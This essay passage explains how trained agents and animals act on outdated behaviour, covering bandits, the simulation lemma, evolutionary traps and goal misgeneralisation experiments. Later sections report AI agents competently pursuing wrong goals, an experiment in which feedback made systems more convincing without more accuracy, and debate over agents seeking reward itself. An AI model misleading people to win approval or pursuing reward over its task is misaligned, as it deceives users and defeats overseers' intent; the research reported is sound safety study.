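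An agent notices losses on its usual path, because it keeps collecting evidence there, but misses opportunities elsewhere. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* that better learning doesn't remove this problem. An agent that loses very little in a stable environment can only rarely try the options it considers inferior, so it can't do well when one of them improves. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, therefore make their agent try a selected set of actions on a fixed schedule, even when these look poor. Besson and colleagues also mention that an agent can do without such forced trials where rewards can only fall, because an option it has neglected can't have become better.

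When a change reverses, a learner that has adapted to it can miss the improvement. Suppose the reward at the first exit drops to 1 for 56 runs and then returns to 4. The cached learner has just switched to the second corridor, whose stored value is 1.31 against 1.30 for the first. Unless it experiments, it will stay there and receive half its original reward. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on a cold one either. A learner that avoids options it rates badly corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner still chooses the disfavoured option, but less often.

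Sometimes an agent sees a new opportunity but is slow to take it. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues placed an agent with a world model in an empty arena and rewarded it for exploring. After 500,000 steps, a magenta ball appeared. The agent took ten times longer to touch the ball than when the ball had been there from the start, whereas animals approach a new object sooner if they already know the room. The agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but it trained its world model on random samples of all its experience, most of which came from the empty arena. Training more on unfamiliar experiences improved its interaction with the ball more than sixfold.

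### How far a value can move

In a larger environment, nobody can list every route and compare the totals. The simulation lemma gives a worst-case estimate from two measures of the size of the change. Researchers usually use it to compare a real environment with an agent's imperfect model of it, but it holds for any two environments with the same states and actions, including one environment before and after a change.

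Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest change in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest change in the probabilities of the next state, adding up the absolute differences. If 1 per cent of the probability moves from one next state to another, one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. Then, for any fixed policy and any starting state,

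|V_new − V_old| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

For rewards between 0 and some other maximum, the second term is multiplied by that maximum, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain it by treating the discount γ as the probability that the task continues after each step. The task then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A change in reward can lower what the agent earns by ε_R on each of those steps. A change in transitions can do more harm, because it can send the agent to the wrong state at any step, and a single such error may lose all the reward that would have followed. The horizon is therefore squared in the second term.

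The table shows the largest possible change in value for two small disturbances. The tighter bound is Lobel and Parr's own.

| Discount | Highest possible value | Rewards change by 0.01 | 1% of probability moves: original lemma | 1% of probability moves: tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original lemma's last figure is useless, since a value that can't exceed 1,000 can't change by 9,990. The lemma counts a fresh 1 per cent of misdirected probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the old and new futures still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

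1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No general bound based on the same two numbers can be tighter, because there is a case that reaches it. An agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. After the change, it has a 1 per cent chance per step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. With a discount of 0.99, its value falls from 100 to about 50, because the discount already acted like a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step and the change roughly doubles that chance.

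Even the tighter bound can be far above the actual drop in return, because it assumes that the change affects every step. In the corridor example, the first exit's reward falls by 3 and the return drops by 1.97, but both versions of the bound allow a drop of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. When only rewards change, an owner can get a much closer estimate by multiplying the size of the change by how often the policy encounters it, with later visits discounted. Here that gives 3 × 0.656 = 1.97, which is exact. The successor representation from the first section stores these discounted visits.

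The lemma also doesn't directly bound regret. When the second exit rises to 6, the old policy's value doesn't change, yet regret is 1.31 per run. But Lobel and Parr show that if the old policy was the best one before the change, its regret is at most 2B, where B is the lemma's bound. The old policy can have lost at most B, and any other policy can have gained at most B, so the other policy is now ahead by at most 2B.

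Csáji and Monostori (2008) proved in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that the best achievable value changes in proportion to small changes in rewards and transitions. They found no such guarantee for changes in the discount rate. An owner who decides to give more weight to the distant future may need a new policy even if nothing else has changed.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

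A fall in reward doesn't prove that a policy is out of date, because some changes reduce the reward without making the policy any less suitable. If the reward at both exits halves, for example, the first exit is still the better one, and a policy that takes it has zero regret.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the dynamics. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them either if the task never ends or every run has the same length, but it can if the agent can influence when a run ends. Suppose each step in the corridors now gives an extra reward of 1, and the agent can stand still. Walking to the first exit is then worth 6.72, while standing still forever is worth 10.

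A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out as follows. Give every state a number Φ, its potential, and replace each reward by

R′ = R + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the last room before the first exit has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero. Entering that room on the fourth step adds a bonus of 9, which is worth 0.729 × 9 = 6.56 at the start. Leaving it on the fifth step subtracts 10, which is worth 0.656 × 10 = 6.56 at the start. The two cancel, so the return from each corridor is unchanged. Without the deduction for leaving, the agent could be drawn to the room by the bonus alone.

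The best policy also stays the best when the environment changes only in parts that no policy can reach, or when a reward's distribution changes but its average does not. For an agent that maximises expected reward, an exit that gives a reward of 8 half the time and 0 otherwise is as good as one that always gives 4.

Finally, a change may be too small to matter. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that an error of a given size can alter the preferred action only where the gap between the values of the best two actions is at most twice that size. In the corridors the gap is 1.31, so the preferred action stays the same as long as neither value changes by more than 0.656. An owner who knows these gaps can look for the states where they are smallest, since the policy is most fragile there.

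In all these cases a fixed policy still does as well as the best one, provided it still recognises its situation and its commands still work. An agent that keeps learning may do worse for a while. Suppose the rewards at both exits fall to 40 per cent of their old values, leaving 1.6 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The learner gradually lowers its estimate for the first corridor, which it uses, but its estimate for the second still dates from before the change. Eventually the second estimate is the higher one, and the learner tries that corridor. With a step size of 0.1, it will visit the worse exit 39 times before it settles on the first one again.

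## What evolutionary mismatch shows about outdated behaviour

Animals, like trained policies, can act on outdated behaviour. An inherited response spreads through a population if animals that have it leave more surviving offspring than those that lack it. This selection depends on past results, so it fits each generation to the environments of its ancestors. If conditions change faster than the response can evolve, it may start to harm the animals that have it, a problem biologists call evolutionary mismatch.

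The usual example of evolutionary mismatch is the human liking for sugar and fat, which steered people towards scarce calories for most of the species' history but now leads many to eat too much. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolution of the polycrisis* that "trap" is the more common term for other animals. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, define an evolutionary trap as a situation where rapid change causes animals to prefer poor resources over better ones. It is also an ecological trap if the animals are choosing where to live or breed. Mismatch is the wider term. A hare that turns white for a winter without snow is mismatched, but it is in a trap only if it also prefers the ground where it stands out.

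### Executing adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that because traits cannot be selected for their future usefulness, present conditions have no part in explaining how an animal is built. Its adaptations, the inherited mechanisms that solved recurring problems for its ancestors, all date from earlier generations. When these mechanisms still produce useful behaviour, it is because the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. In a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", where fitness means roughly success in leaving descendants.

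The same entry illustrates the difference with taste. Suppose someone's diet has too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, lettuce should start to taste delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. If they execute an adaptation to an environment where calories were scarce, cheeseburgers should still taste good, and they do.

One objection is that this confuses why a trait exists with how it works. A chess program looks for the best move by executing instructions. Similarly, an animal might maximise its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, using expectations that come from an earlier environment and are sometimes wrong.

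The objection is right that both descriptions can be true. Selection explains why people have a taste for sugar, which in turn explains why they reach for biscuits. But the two descriptions are not equally useful for predicting what happens after a change. A chess program re-estimates its prospects every turn, so an unexpected move by its opponent can change what it does. A taste bud doesn't estimate how many descendants a person will have, so learning about the dangers of sugar doesn't make it taste worse. A defender of the maximising view can always add that the taste bud is set up for famine, but they must first find out which cues it responds to, and the other description begins with those cues.

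Some biologists went further than the objection. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that biological explanations of widespread current behaviour must appeal to its contribution to current fitness. This is wrong because a mechanism's present effects come too late to have caused it to evolve.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that animals pursue goals. Some psychological mechanisms adjust behaviour until the animal reaches a state it represents internally, but that state need not be "more descendants". For example, someone may use an up-to-date map to plan a trip to a better ice-cream shop, even though the liking that motivates the trip is outdated. Evolutionary mismatch therefore includes both cached routines and the skilled pursuit of an outdated goal. The latter resembles goal misgeneralisation, which the next section covers. Tooby and Cosmides add that planning also depends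 on inherited ways of sorting new situations into familiar kinds.

### When a cue stops predicting the outcome

When an animal has to choose, it can rarely observe the outcome that matters, such as how many of its eggs will hatch, so it responds to a cue that used to accompany that outcome. Selection favours the response as long as a good outcome is likely given the cue. A change in the environment can reduce that likelihood to almost zero, while the animal keeps the tendency to respond that evolved under ancestral conditions.

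Many insects that lay their eggs in water find it by horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction. Water reflects such light, and for most of these insects' history few other large surfaces did. Asphalt, glass and dark car paint now do so too, often more strongly than water, so an insect that prefers stronger polarisation will prefer a road to a river. Natural waters polarise 30 to 70 per cent of the light they reflect and man-made objects commonly 80 to 99 per cent, according to Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*.

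*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports this at a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. Female mayflies fly upstream before laying their eggs, and on warm nights in late summer huge swarms stopped at the bridge. Its lamps drew them up from the river, and the asphalt below reflected horizontally polarised light. The females avoided the bridge's concrete, which did not polarise light. Some landed on the road at once, laid their eggs and died within about 15 minutes, while others circled the lamps first. By the end of the night, a layer of mayflies and eggs several centimetres thick covered parts of the road.

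To test the effect of polarisation alone, the researchers placed polarised and unpolarised lights of equal intensity above the river on four evenings. They counted about 150,000 mayflies in 1,500 photographs, and the polarised light attracted five to ten times as many as the unpolarised light. Ordinary torches also drew mayflies out of the swarms, so the lamps lure the insects too, bringing them close enough for polarised light to attract them.

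A parasite can fall into the same trap through its host. Nematomorph worms live inside praying mantids but need water for the next stage of their lives, and infected mantids move towards horizontally polarised light and jump into water. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* reports that strong polarisation is a reliable sign of year-round water, but that asphalt polarises light to a similar degree. In a field experiment, infected mantids walked on asphalt more often than on cement.

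### A cue that fails a month later

Polarised light misleads an insect immediately, but in lake sturgeon the cue may still be accurate when the adults respond to it, and the harm comes weeks later. Sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and the moon, and early spawners start around a new moon. In cold water, their larvae need about 30 days before they drift downstream, so they drift around the next new moon, when darkness hides them and predators have many other small animals to eat.

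Warmer water upsets this timing. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (Riedy, Wassink and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which young sturgeon at 18.3°C were ready to drift 13.5 days sooner than those at 15.4°C. That is almost half a lunar cycle, enough to move the drift from new moon to full moon.

To measure the cost, Riedy and colleagues divided the eggs of eight families between water at 10°C and at 18°C. The cold-water larvae averaged 21.9 millimetres and the warm-water larvae 19.1. In 64 trials, the researchers released larvae into an artificial stream with two rock bass, a common predator, and counted the survivors after an hour. They varied the light and the number of prey, which included young fish and insects of other species. Their fitted model implies these survival rates:

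| Larvae and light | Many prey | Few prey |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water, dark | 69% | 17% |
| Warm water, dark | 58% | 19% |
| Cold water, moonlight | 43% | 10% |
| Warm water, moonlight | 19% | 6% |

When other prey is plentiful, warmth and moonlight together cut larval survival from 69 to 19 per cent, far more than either does alone. When other prey is scarce, survival is poor in every case. The experiment is good evidence that drifting at the wrong time lowers survival. It doesn't establish that sturgeon are already in an evolutionary trap, because it tested larvae and not whether adults pass up a better spawning date.

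### How bad a trap can be

In an equal-preference trap, animals choose the poor option as readily as the good one, while in a severe trap they prefer the poor one. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* (Hale, Colombo and colleagues, 2019), a study of Australian midges, uses this distinction. By this standard the mayflies' trap is severe, and it is made worse because eggs on dry asphalt do not hatch and a female dies before she could learn from the result.

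To identify a trap, a researcher has to measure both where animals choose to live or breed and how well they survive and reproduce there, preferably over the whole life cycle. A preference for a place that looks bad is not enough evidence. When Hale and colleagues offered midges water from four urban wetlands, the females preferred water from the sites with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived just as well there. Females partly avoided very salty water but still laid some eggs in it, and fewer of these hatched and grew into adults.

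### When learning is worth having

Learning might get an animal out of an evolutionary trap, but selection does not always favour the ability to learn. In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto argue that the kind of response that evolves depends on how the ancestral environment varied, but they do not test this with a formal model.

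| Ancestral environment | What selection may favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant across generations | A fixed trait | Zebra stripes |
| One of a few conditions for a whole lifetime | A one-time switch set by a cue | Water fleas that grow armour where there are predators |
| A few conditions that alternate within a lifetime | A reversible switch | Behaviour that changes with the seasons |
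| Many conditions, with enough repetition to learn from | Learning by trial and error | Sticklebacks that find better ways to handle food |

Both kinds of switch work like the rat's separate stored values for hungry and full days, except that the responses are inherited instead of learned.

A rough calculation shows why learning needs repetition. Suppose an animal faces the same choice N times in its life and wastes k of them finding out which option is good. It then chooses well in a fraction 1 − k/N of cases. If an inherited response is right in a fraction p of cases, learning is better when

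k/N < 1 − p

A learner that makes ten choices and wastes two learning which option is good is right 80 per cent of the time. If the good option changes twice, it has to learn three times, wastes six choices and is right only 40 per cent of the time. A mayfly with a single choice gains nothing from learning.

### When the learning rule is out of date

Red-necked grebes live for many years and breed repeatedly, so they should be able to learn to escape a trap. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, followed marked birds on Polish carp ponds between 1996 and 2014. Ponds stocked with newly hatched carp offer little food in spring but plenty by the time the chicks need it. Year-old carp feed the adults well when they arrive, but later these fish are too large for the chicks to swallow, and they eat or drive out the chicks' other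 prey, so many broods die. Fish farmers change the stocks from year to year, so a good pond may be a poor one the next year.

The grebes follow a win-stay, lose-switch rule. In 93 decisions, they returned to 41 of 53 good ponds and left 33 of 40 poor ones. They also gathered information before moving. Kloskowski saw 16 breeders from poor ponds visiting other ponds, and 13 of them nested the next year on a pond they had visited. In 25 of the 33 moves away from poor ponds, the new pond had been good the year before. Even so, 26 of the 33 moves ended on a pond that was now poor, while 18 of the abandoned ponds had become good.

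The rule works only if a pond's quality one year predicts its quality the next. Suppose half of all ponds are good each year and a good pond stays good with probability q. A bird that moves to a pond that was good last year then has probability q of getting a good one, while a bird that picks at random has probability one half. If q is below one half, following the rule is worse than picking at random. Kloskowski expects the rule to work well for grebes on natural lakes, where the food supply is steadier.

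The results show that learning can fail even when the animal remembers correctly. A grebe learns which ponds were good, but it inherits the tendency to rely on last year's results, and nothing it learns about individual ponds corrects this. Kloskowski therefore doubts that visiting more ponds would help unless this tendency also changed. The results do not show that the birds should have stayed put, because only seven stayed on poor ponds, three of which turned good, and that sample is too small to compare with the movers.

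### Ten generations of choosing

If individuals can't correct a preference, selection across generations might. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, tested this in spider mites, plant pests that can produce a new generation in about two weeks. In each of twelve populations, they put 100 females where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf, waited 24 hours, and bred only from those on the required plant. The required plant was always tomato for four populations, always cucumber for another four, and alternated between the two for the rest. Between tests, all the mites lived on tomato.

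After ten generations, the mites still tended to choose cucumber, and this preference had not clearly changed in any group. At the start, females had about as many offspring on either plant, but by the end they had fewer on cucumber than on tomato. The trap arose because the mites, not the plants, had changed. They had kept their ability to live on tomato but lost some of their ability to live on cucumber, probably through random genetic change in small populations.

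The mites' preference most likely stayed the same because they had too little inherited variation in it. Selection can only act on variation that already exists, and the experiment began with 100 individuals from a laboratory stock. A larger population, or one from the wild, might have responded, so the result doesn't show that such preferences never evolve.

Mortier and Bonte expect a trap's persistence to depend on where the preference comes from. If animals inherit the preference directly, the trap can last. If they prefer the kind of place where they grew up, the trap should fade, because the few that end up in the better habitat have more offspring, which then prefer that habitat. Spider mites partly work this way, since those raised on tomato chose it more often than those raised on cucumber did. An animal that compares how well it does in each place should avoid the trap altogether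 if it judges accurately.

### Doubts about mismatch

Claims about human mismatch are especially hard to test because they require knowing what a trait did for people's ancestors as well as what it does now, and it is easy to invent a Stone Age use for almost any modern habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes evolutionary psychologists as looking for mental mechanisms that helped Pleistocene hunter-gatherers with tasks such as choosing a mate or remembering where to find edible plants, but such behaviour leaves few traces. Studies of living animals can provide better evidence, but Mortier and Bonte complain that researchers have been quick to diagnose ecological traps without data on individual choices or on preferences before the environment changed.

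Many species also cope with changed surroundings. Dragonflies sometimes mistake other surfaces for water, and *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators* describes pairs laying eggs on the metallic-green bonnet of a parked car. But when Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays beside water at 20 sites in western Mexico, most of the local dragonfly and damselfly species were not drawn to the trays that strongly polarised light. The researchers had expected insects near towns, where there are many cars, to have evolved a weaker attraction than those in a nature reserve, but they found few significant differences. Perhaps selection was weak, or the insects relied on other cues. The study recorded 130 males and only 6 females, so it provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

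Even a complete record of past behaviour may not show which animals will cope when their environment changes. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, use a standard model in which pairs of animals compete for a resource worth V. A "hawk" takes the resource from a "dove", two doves share it, and two hawks fight at a cost C, for an average payoff of (V − C)/2 each. With V = 1 and C = 2, evolution leads to hawkish behaviour half the time. This could be because half the animals always play hawk, because every animal chooses at random with equal odds, or because every animal judges V and plays hawk with probability V/C. An observer who counted fights could not tell these three populations apart until V changed.

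| How animals choose | Average payoff, V = 1 | V falls to 0.5 | V rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hawks and doves | 0.25 | Hawks −0.125, doves 0.125 | Hawks 0.625, doves 0.375 |
| Each plays hawk half the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adjusts to V | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The flexible animals do best when the resource loses value but worst when it gains value, because then they all fight more. A single flexible animal among rigid ones would still gain by adjusting, so the loss comes from all the animals adjusting at once.

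### From inherited responses to trained policies

A cached policy shares the two features that make animals vulnerable to traps. It responds to whatever in its input accompanied reward, as the Pong agents did to the opponent's paddle, and it has no access to the reason the response worked, so it can't check whether that reason still holds. An owner can examine the policy much as biologists examined the mayflies, by finding out which signal it uses and what else in the new environment produces that signal, perhaps more strongly than the original source. If the agent keeps learning, the owner could also check, based on the grebe example, whether the step size and weighting of old experience that its designers chose still suit the rate at which the environment changes.

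The comparison is limited because evolution and reinforcement learning store and correct behaviour differently. Selection keeps or removes inherited variants according to how whole lives turn out, and it stores no estimate of what a single action is worth. A reinforcement learner can lower the value of an action after one bad result, whereas the mites' preference did not change for ten generations. A fixed policy gets neither kind of correction until someone retrains it.

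Developers can also do things that natural selection cannot. They can train a policy for conditions that have not yet arrived, and they can copy an improvement to every machine overnight. But a thousand robots with the same policy may all make the same mistake, because copying removes the variety that protects a population. Some spider mites in every generation, for example, went to the tomato leaf, and their offspring could have kept the population going.

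## Telling breakdown from competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

When the environment changes, a trained policy can lose its skill or competently pursue the wrong outcome. The mayflies that laid their eggs on a road did the second, flying and navigating as well as ever. Reward drops in both cases, but an agent that bumps into walls needs different treatment from one that moves smoothly to the wrong place.

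*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both failures. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though its input included the reward it had just received.

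### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. The paper calls the training reward the intended objective and the reward that fits the agent's new behaviour the behavioural objective.

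To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One treats it as heading for some goal, and the other as a device that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

p(path | goal-seeking agent) > p(path | device)

where each side averages over many possible goals or devices. Langosco and colleagues tried this on constructed paths through a grid. If a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that it came from a goal-seeking agent. If it wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so in their other experiments the researchers looked for a plausible rival goal that fitted the behaviour.

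Shah and colleagues set three conditions for competent pursuit of the wrong outcome. In the new setting, the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and it must fit some other goal. A model counts as capable if it could learn the task with little tuning relative to training from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

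This definition applies to any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. For example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, it first output a request for the value of 6.

The two definitions can also disagree about the same agent. Suppose a warehouse robot travels smoothly to the shelf that used to hold a parcel, but the parcel is now on a shelf too high for the robot's arm. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot is pursuing something and earning little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, since the robot couldn't fetch the parcel even with the right goal.

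Neither definition covers a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls that problem goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. An agent with a misspecified reward typically scores well on that reward while its owner is unhappy, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly even on the reward used to train it.

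### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually passing the coin without collecting it.

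This is hard to see from the score alone, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Its small advantage could come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

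In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was made invisible. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

The agents might have been heading for the wall behind the coin rather than for the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the network's value estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The stored action preferences and the stored values therefore favoured different outcomes, neither of which was reaching the coin.

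### Keys without chests

The other well-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys in its inventory appeared in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened. Its reward was much lower than in training.

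This is the clearest case of an agent still pursuing a reinforced means after it stops serving its end, because a key never had any value of its own. Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. Every key lets the agent open one more chest, so collecting another key is always worthwhile. The agent learns to value keys because they lead to the reward in the chests, just as the rat learned to value the lever because it led to the pellet. Now suppose a test maze has eight keys and four chests. Only the numbers have changed, but the agent can now use at most four keys, so the other four are useless.

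The direct loss from hoarding can be small. If each of the four surplus keys takes 30 steps to fetch, the agent opens the last chest 120 steps late, which reduces the chest's value by about 11 per cent at the experiment's discount factor of 0.999. The loss is much larger if the agent never opens the chest.

Shah and colleagues found a milder version in a game where an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it. The agent can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster but earns no reward. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In runs of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, did not do this.

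A means can also become a goal because the designer puts it into the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. If a designer had added a small bonus for each key to speed up training, a key-hoarding agent would be following its reward function correctly. The owner would then have to change the reward, not just the training mazes.

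### How much the coin had to move

In CoinRun, a little variation in the coin's position during training was enough to teach agents to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to do so if the position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels (about 2,000 levels). Shah and colleagues varied the position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

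An agent trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation in its training. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in tests, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. The 2 per cent figure is therefore not a rule of thumb for other tasks.

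### Why training can't separate goals that coincide

An agent learns about its goal only through reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" yield the same reward at every step, and so the same changes to the network. Two training runs with the same random choices, one rewarding the coin and the other rewarding the end, would produce identical agents. More training on such levels makes the agent more skilful but gives it no evidence about which goal its designer meant.

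*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from a rival and those that don't. The danger is greatest when almost no training levels distinguish the two goals but almost all later levels do. If 2 per cent of training levels distinguish them, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points on each of those levels, so its average training score is at most 0.2 points below the maximum of 10. An owner could easily overlook that difference, but it can be enough for the learning algorithm to correct the goal.

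When nothing in training separates two goals, which one the agent pursues depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pursue a rival goal when it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. But it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, so it usually followed colour rather than shape.

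In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents generally gave more weight to shape than to colour, and their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

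In the same experiment, most of the agents went through a second stage of training with a different target. Their preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features the second target lacked. Retraining an agent for a new goal therefore may not remove the old goal.

### When better predictions make the failure worse

A better world model should help an agent that has lost its skill because its predictions are out of date. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that a better world model could make goal misgeneralisation worse. It considers a planner that has learned to predict both the outcomes of its actions and the reward each outcome will bring. If its reward predictions are systematically wrong, predicting outcomes more accurately lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

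For example, a planner in the key maze might assign one point to each key it holds and none to an open chest. If it predicted its movements poorly, it would run into some chests and open them by accident, but with accurate predictions it could collect every key and avoid the chests, because opening one uses up a key.

Ngo and colleagues offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result. However, Shah and colleagues describe a tree-chopping agent that shows how greater skill can do harm. The agent earned reward for each tree it felled, and new trees grew faster when more were left standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, there were plenty of trees. Once it became good, it felled nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it never recovered.

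### Do trained agents seek reward itself?

The coin, the keys and the shields are all things in the agent's environment. An agent could also pursue reward itself, a goal that always matches what training rewards. Researchers disagree about whether trained agents come to do this.

Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), saying that reward shapes an agent's dispositions by strengthening the computations that led to it, but does not become the agent's aim. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and grabbing rubbish. If the robot later discovers that the button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because its past decisions were about rubbish. Turner would call the robot a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose the reward over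 completing the task when it could have only one.

Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that goes with reward, such as a full bin. Natural selection, similarly, favoured fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent explores far more than a real one would. A person, for example, doesn't have to become addicted to a drug merely because it would be rewarding.

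Turner limited the argument to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The planner in the first section is a simple example, since it chooses actions by their predicted reward.

Another reply concerns capable agents trained on many tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that an agent with a collection of separate habits does poorly whenever training introduces a new task, while one that can work out what will earn reward does well immediately. Training would therefore strengthen the general strategy of working out what earns reward. Turner allowed for something like this if the range of tasks was broad, but had not analysed agents that begin as language models. These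 agents have been trained on text about reward and how developers use it before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward.
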